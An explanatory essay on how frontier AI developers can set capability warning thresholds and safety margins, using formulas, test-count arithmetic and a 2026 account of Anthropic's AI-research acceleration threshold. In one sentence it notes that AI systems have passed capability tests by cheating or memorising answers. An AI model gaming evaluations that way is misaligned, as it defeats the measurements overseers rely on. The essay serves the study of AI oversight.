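Other industries start from the harm they want to avoid. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. Under US aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

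A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but much harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base their decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities.

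Suppose a government will tolerate at most one successful attack of a certain kind every ten years, or 0.1 a year. Ten groups a year would each make one attempt if they had a suitable model, and each group has a 2% chance of having everything else it needs. If the model completes its part of an attack with probability p, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.02 × p, or 0.2p a year. To keep this within the limit, p can be at most 50%, so 50% is the capability threshold. With 20 groups, the threshold would be 25%.

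The number of groups in such a calculation is usually a guess, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to guess low. Koessler and colleagues mention this incentive as a drawback of risk thresholds. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk society should accept.

The amount of computation used in training is an even weaker indicator of risk, but developers can predict it and measure it early. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a first filter for models that need closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act uses it in roughly this way, with stricter duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

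### The margin formula

A model can pass the warning threshold the day after a test. The developer then finds out only at the next test and needs further time to put safeguards in place, while its models keep improving. The test itself may also have understated what the model can do. The margin has to cover all of this:

safety margin = g × (T + R) + e

Here g is the rate of progress per month, T the number of months between tests, R the number of months needed to respond, and e an allowance for weak elicitation. T should include the time it takes to analyse the results.

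As in chess, percentages are a poor scale for steady progress. A better one is the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Elo ratings use the same scale in different units, and one log-odds point equals 174 rating points.

Suppose the capability threshold is a 50% success rate, which is log-odds of 0, and progress is 0.5 log-odds a month. If tests are three months apart and responding takes another three months, the margin must cover six months of progress, or 3 log-odds. The warning threshold is then at log-odds of −3, a success rate of 4.7%. Adding an allowance of 1 for weak elicitation lowers it to −4, or 1.8%.

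A gain of half a point a month in log-odds is plausible. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the success rate on a task rises from 1% to 50% in about ten months under Ord's original model, an average gain of 0.46 points a month. METR's curve with β = 1 gives 0.19 points a month for the same doubling time, so the choice of curve alone can change the margin by a factor of more than two.

The elicitation allowance of 1 is modest. Better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on software flaws from 5% to 71%, a gain of 3.8 points in log-odds. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software bugs, switching from simple tools to the best public ones raised the score by 1.2 points. A developer who expected a gain as large as GPT-4 Turbo's would need to set the warning threshold in the example at about 0.1%.

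### Fifty attempts without a success

A developer who sets the warning threshold at 1.8% also has to be able to detect a success rate that low. A model with a 1.8% success rate has a 40% chance of failing 50 attempts in a row. A developer who sees 50 failures and no successes cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of nearly 6%, which is above the warning threshold.

If a model succeeds in 1.8% of attempts, the developer needs about 165 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. AISI made twelve attempts with GPT-6 Astra on its hardest simulated network, at a median cost of $429. At that price, 165 attempts would cost about $71,000, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

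More attempts also produce more false alarms if a single success counts as a warning. A model with a success rate of 0.5% has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 165 attempts, even though at the assumed rate of progress it is still two and a half months short of the warning threshold. This error is tolerable if the first response takes little effort, such as testing the model further with more attempts.

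A partial-credit score can give the same warning with far fewer attempts, if the developer has checked that it predicts full success. Suppose a task has 32 equally hard steps and each attempt ends at the first mistake. A full success rate of 1.8% then corresponds to an average of about 7 completed steps, and a rate of 50% to about 23. Twenty attempts can measure an average near 7 to within about three steps, so the developer could set the warning at 7. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps in AISI's 32-step attack was well past the warning. One hard step near the end would still make the average misleading.

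### When progress speeds up

The margin is very sensitive to the rate of progress. The table uses the same three months between tests, three months to respond and elicitation allowance of 1.

| Progress in log-odds per month | Safety margin | Warning threshold | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.6% | 38 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.8% | about 165 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.09% | about 3,300 |
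| 1.5 | 10 | 0.005% | about 66,000 |

Counting full successes is hardly a practical way to get a warning at the two faster rates. At $429 each, the attempts in the last row would cost about $28 million for one task and one model.

A developer who sets the warning threshold at 1.8% and does not notice that the rate of progress has doubled loses all the time set aside to respond. The part of the margin meant to cover six months of progress now covers only three, so a model can go from just below the warning threshold to the capability threshold between two tests.

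Progress on a single task can be faster than any rate in the table. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate on AISI's hardest network was 5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 74%, the lowest rate consistent with its results, the gain was 4 log-odds points in two months. Part of that gain may come from the test's limits, but a developer who planned for half a point a month could have underestimated the rate of progress by a factor of up to four.

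A developer can control its testing and response times more easily than the rate of progress. If it tests every month and can respond within one month, and progress is a full point per month, the margin is 3 points, including the elicitation allowance. The warning threshold then goes back up to 4.7%, which about 62 attempts would be enough to detect. Building safeguards in advance shortens the response time and so also makes the warning easier to detect.

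### The cost of acting too early or too late

The formula so far uses a single best guess for the rate of progress. If that guess is as likely to be too low as too high, the safeguards will be late half the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is for safeguards to be late than early.

Let q be the chance that the model crosses the capability threshold before the developer's next opportunity to act could take effect. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and M the cost of a miss. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of q × M. Acting is therefore better when

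q > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once q exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%.

To apply the rule, the developer needs a range of possible rates instead of one number. Suppose the expected rate is 0.5 points a month, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the developer waits for the next test, safeguards will be ready in six months, and the model will have gained 3 points on average by then, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Setting the warning threshold 3 points below the capability threshold gives a q of 50%, which is right only if both errors are equally bad. Lowering q to 4.8% requires a margin of 5.5 points, which puts the warning threshold at 0.4% before any allowance for elicitation.

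The rule assumes that the response prevents all of the harm. If safeguards would prevent only half of it, M should be halved, and the developer in the first example should act at 9.1% instead of 4.8%. The rule also treats acting as a single decision, but some responses are far less burdensome than others. A developer can run more tests at a very low q, start building safeguards at a higher q, and restrict the model only when q is higher still.

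### How far tests lag behind ability

Even frequent tests can miss an ability that a model already has. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models this delay by placing all dangers on a single scale of severity. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, and a function r describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If the model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the evaluator has detected the crossing is

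1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

The chance that tests have detected a crossing is zero at the moment the model crosses the threshold, and it grows only as the model moves further past it. Suppose we measure that distance in months of progress and the tests have a constant sensitivity of 0.5 per month. The chance of having detected the crossing is then 39% after one month, 78% after three and 95% after six, and the average delay before detection is two months.

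An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of an alarm by the time the model reaches the capability threshold therefore has to lower the alarm level by six months' worth of progress. At half a point a month, that adds 3 points to the margin, although some of this overlaps with the allowance for weak elicitation.

The delay is longer when the tests have a gap. If no test covers the first four months of progress beyond the threshold, there is no chance of detecting the crossing during those months. Hacking tests nearly had such a gap in 2026, when models had mastered the standard single tasks and AISI was still building harder networks. The authors recommend spending on tests near the current frontier and on tests of more severe dangers, because the latter limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed. They also warn that competition between developers can keep people from building good tests or acting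 on the results.

The model is theoretical, and its numbers depend on a sensitivity that evaluators can hardly measure. It also assumes that a test never detects an ability the AI lacks, although real AI systems have passed tests by cheating or by remembering the answers. Under this assumption its estimate can only be too low, so the model doesn't account for false alarms.

### Rules that developers and regulators use

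At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk. Most published rules describe the thresholds in words and don't specify the size of the margin. The table gives the date of each version because companies revise these rules often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

| Rules | Trigger | Safety margin | Timing of tests or reports | Duty on crossing |
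|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Described abilities, or a doubled pace of AI progress | No number, but expected progress can count | Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much riskier models | Company's planned safeguards, with outside review in some cases |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Critical capability levels" | Early-warning tests with a safety buffer | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | A response plan |
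| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" capability | No number | Not a fixed interval | Safeguards before release for High, and also during development for Critical |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Risk tiers that each company defines | Required, but the company chooses its size | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models | No further development or release until the risk is acceptable |

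Google DeepMind's 2024 framework comes closest to the formula. Its early-warning tests were meant to flag when a model might reach a given capability level before the next round of testing, so they address the g × T part of the margin. The voluntary EU code lists weak elicitation and later capability improvements among the uncertainties the margin has to cover.

Some developers rate a model as dangerous because they cannot rule an ability out, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. How much time this gains a developer depends on the success rate it has to exclude. Five straight failures rule out a success rate of 50% at 95% confidence, but leave no margin. Ruling out 1.8% takes about 165 straight failures.

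Scheduling tests by growth in effective compute, rather than by calendar, keeps the amount of growth between tests constant when progress speeds up. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which it normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more hardware and threefold from better algorithms. If progress became twice as fast, it would grow 81-fold in a year. A sixfold increase would then take about five months instead of ten, so a developer who tests at every sixfold increase would test twice as often. With tests every six months, effective compute would grow ninefold between tests instead of threefold.

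Under Anthropic's timetable, a model that the company starts using internally just after a report's cut-off date could be in use for about seven months before a full report covers it. The cut-off can be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. Outside reviewers then have another 30 days to comment. To shorten this gap, Anthropic promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones.

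The policy has also become less definite about the margin. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to go without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The 2026 version relies on written arguments about risk and says that Anthropic cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It says earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible for AI research but does not set any.

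Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow its recommendations for the industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomes the new reports as more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI prefers honesty about such limits to promises that a company would not keep, but fears that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

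### A threshold for faster AI research

AI research is a special case because it affects every other margin. If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and dangerous skills speed up in proportion, g doubles for hacking and biology as well. In the earlier example, this lowers the right warning threshold from 1.8% to 0.09%.

Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for this danger, either of which is enough. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate of any extended period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

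An acceleration in AI progress is hard to detect quickly. Suppose the pace of progress doubles overnight and an analyst measures its average over the past 12 months. The average will have risen by a factor of only 1.25 after three months and 1.5 after six, and it won't reach 2 until a year after the change. A company that waits for the measured average to double will therefore react a year late. A warning threshold of 1.5 would cut the delay to six months.

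For most of 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, it described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends.

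The assessment then changed within weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the filings for Anthropic's planned share sale.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's or METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first filing warns that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
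| 2 November | An amendment says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold and that this kind of late recognition has already happened |
| 5 November | METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 judges, with uncertainty, that the model does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | A second amendment declares the threshold met |

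The last two assessments are compatible because the system card concerns one model. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

### How close the measurements were

The estimate in the August report was closer to 2 than the public could see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as having a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "less than 2" was true of the estimate but gave readers little information about the danger.

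In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The review became public on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

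METR published a broader study the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The study's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

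If we treat the main interval as a range of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. By the cost rule, that justifies acting unless a false alarm would do at least two thirds as much harm as a miss. However, the calculation covers only the statistical error of one index. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

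METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which would still meet the policy's requirement of a substantial contribution.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers. More computing power also contributes to progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, its output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner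 at a faster pace.

That figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but METR's studies show that people judge such gains badly. The estimate also depends heavily on the square root. If computing power for experiments mattered less, a much smaller gain in labour would produce the same doubling.

### Acting on a forecast

The case for acting on forecasts is that benchmark results show how fast research was going when people built the tested models, and the safeguards in Anthropic's policy take time. These include recording and analysing all critical AI development work, ambitious security research and thorough tests of the models' alignment. If Cotra is right that acceleration could compound, progress may speed up again while a company waits a few months for confirmation.

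Recent forecasts of research speed have tended to be too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Estimates from Anthropic's data rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 as newer models came in. A warning based on the earlier forecasts would have come too late, so forecasts are still worth using but need a wider margin.

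The main objection to warning thresholds is that outsiders cannot check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to Zinner, this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers, which is a real concern if faster progress is itself the danger. But the redactions leave the public to trust the company's judgement about its own future models.

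Anthropic also has mixed incentives. 杨 (2026) observes in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that telling investors AI speeds up its research supports the company's claim to a technical lead, while the safety limits that follow could slow its business. A company could use a forecast to justify delay as easily as action, for example by citing slower expected progress to explain why a measured doubling does not count. A safer rule would let forecasts bring safeguards forward but never postpone them once a measurement has reached the threshold.

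It is unclear what the declaration of 10 November obliges Anthropic to do. The policy guarantees an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold for AI research. The wording does not settle whether that duty has begun if expected progress has met the threshold but no current model has crossed it. A separate commitment to delay development applies only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. In the earlier amendment, it had said it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

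Other developers may apply a different standard to similar evidence. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google DeepMind's levels for automated AI research as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30%.

A company could make its forecast testable without revealing how it trains its models. For example, it could publish a forecast that gives a 70% chance of capabilities improving at more than twice the old rate over the next 12 months, name the index it will use to measure this, and let an outside evaluator check the result. Anthropic's filing does not give the expected size of the acceleration, its date, or the models that will cause it.
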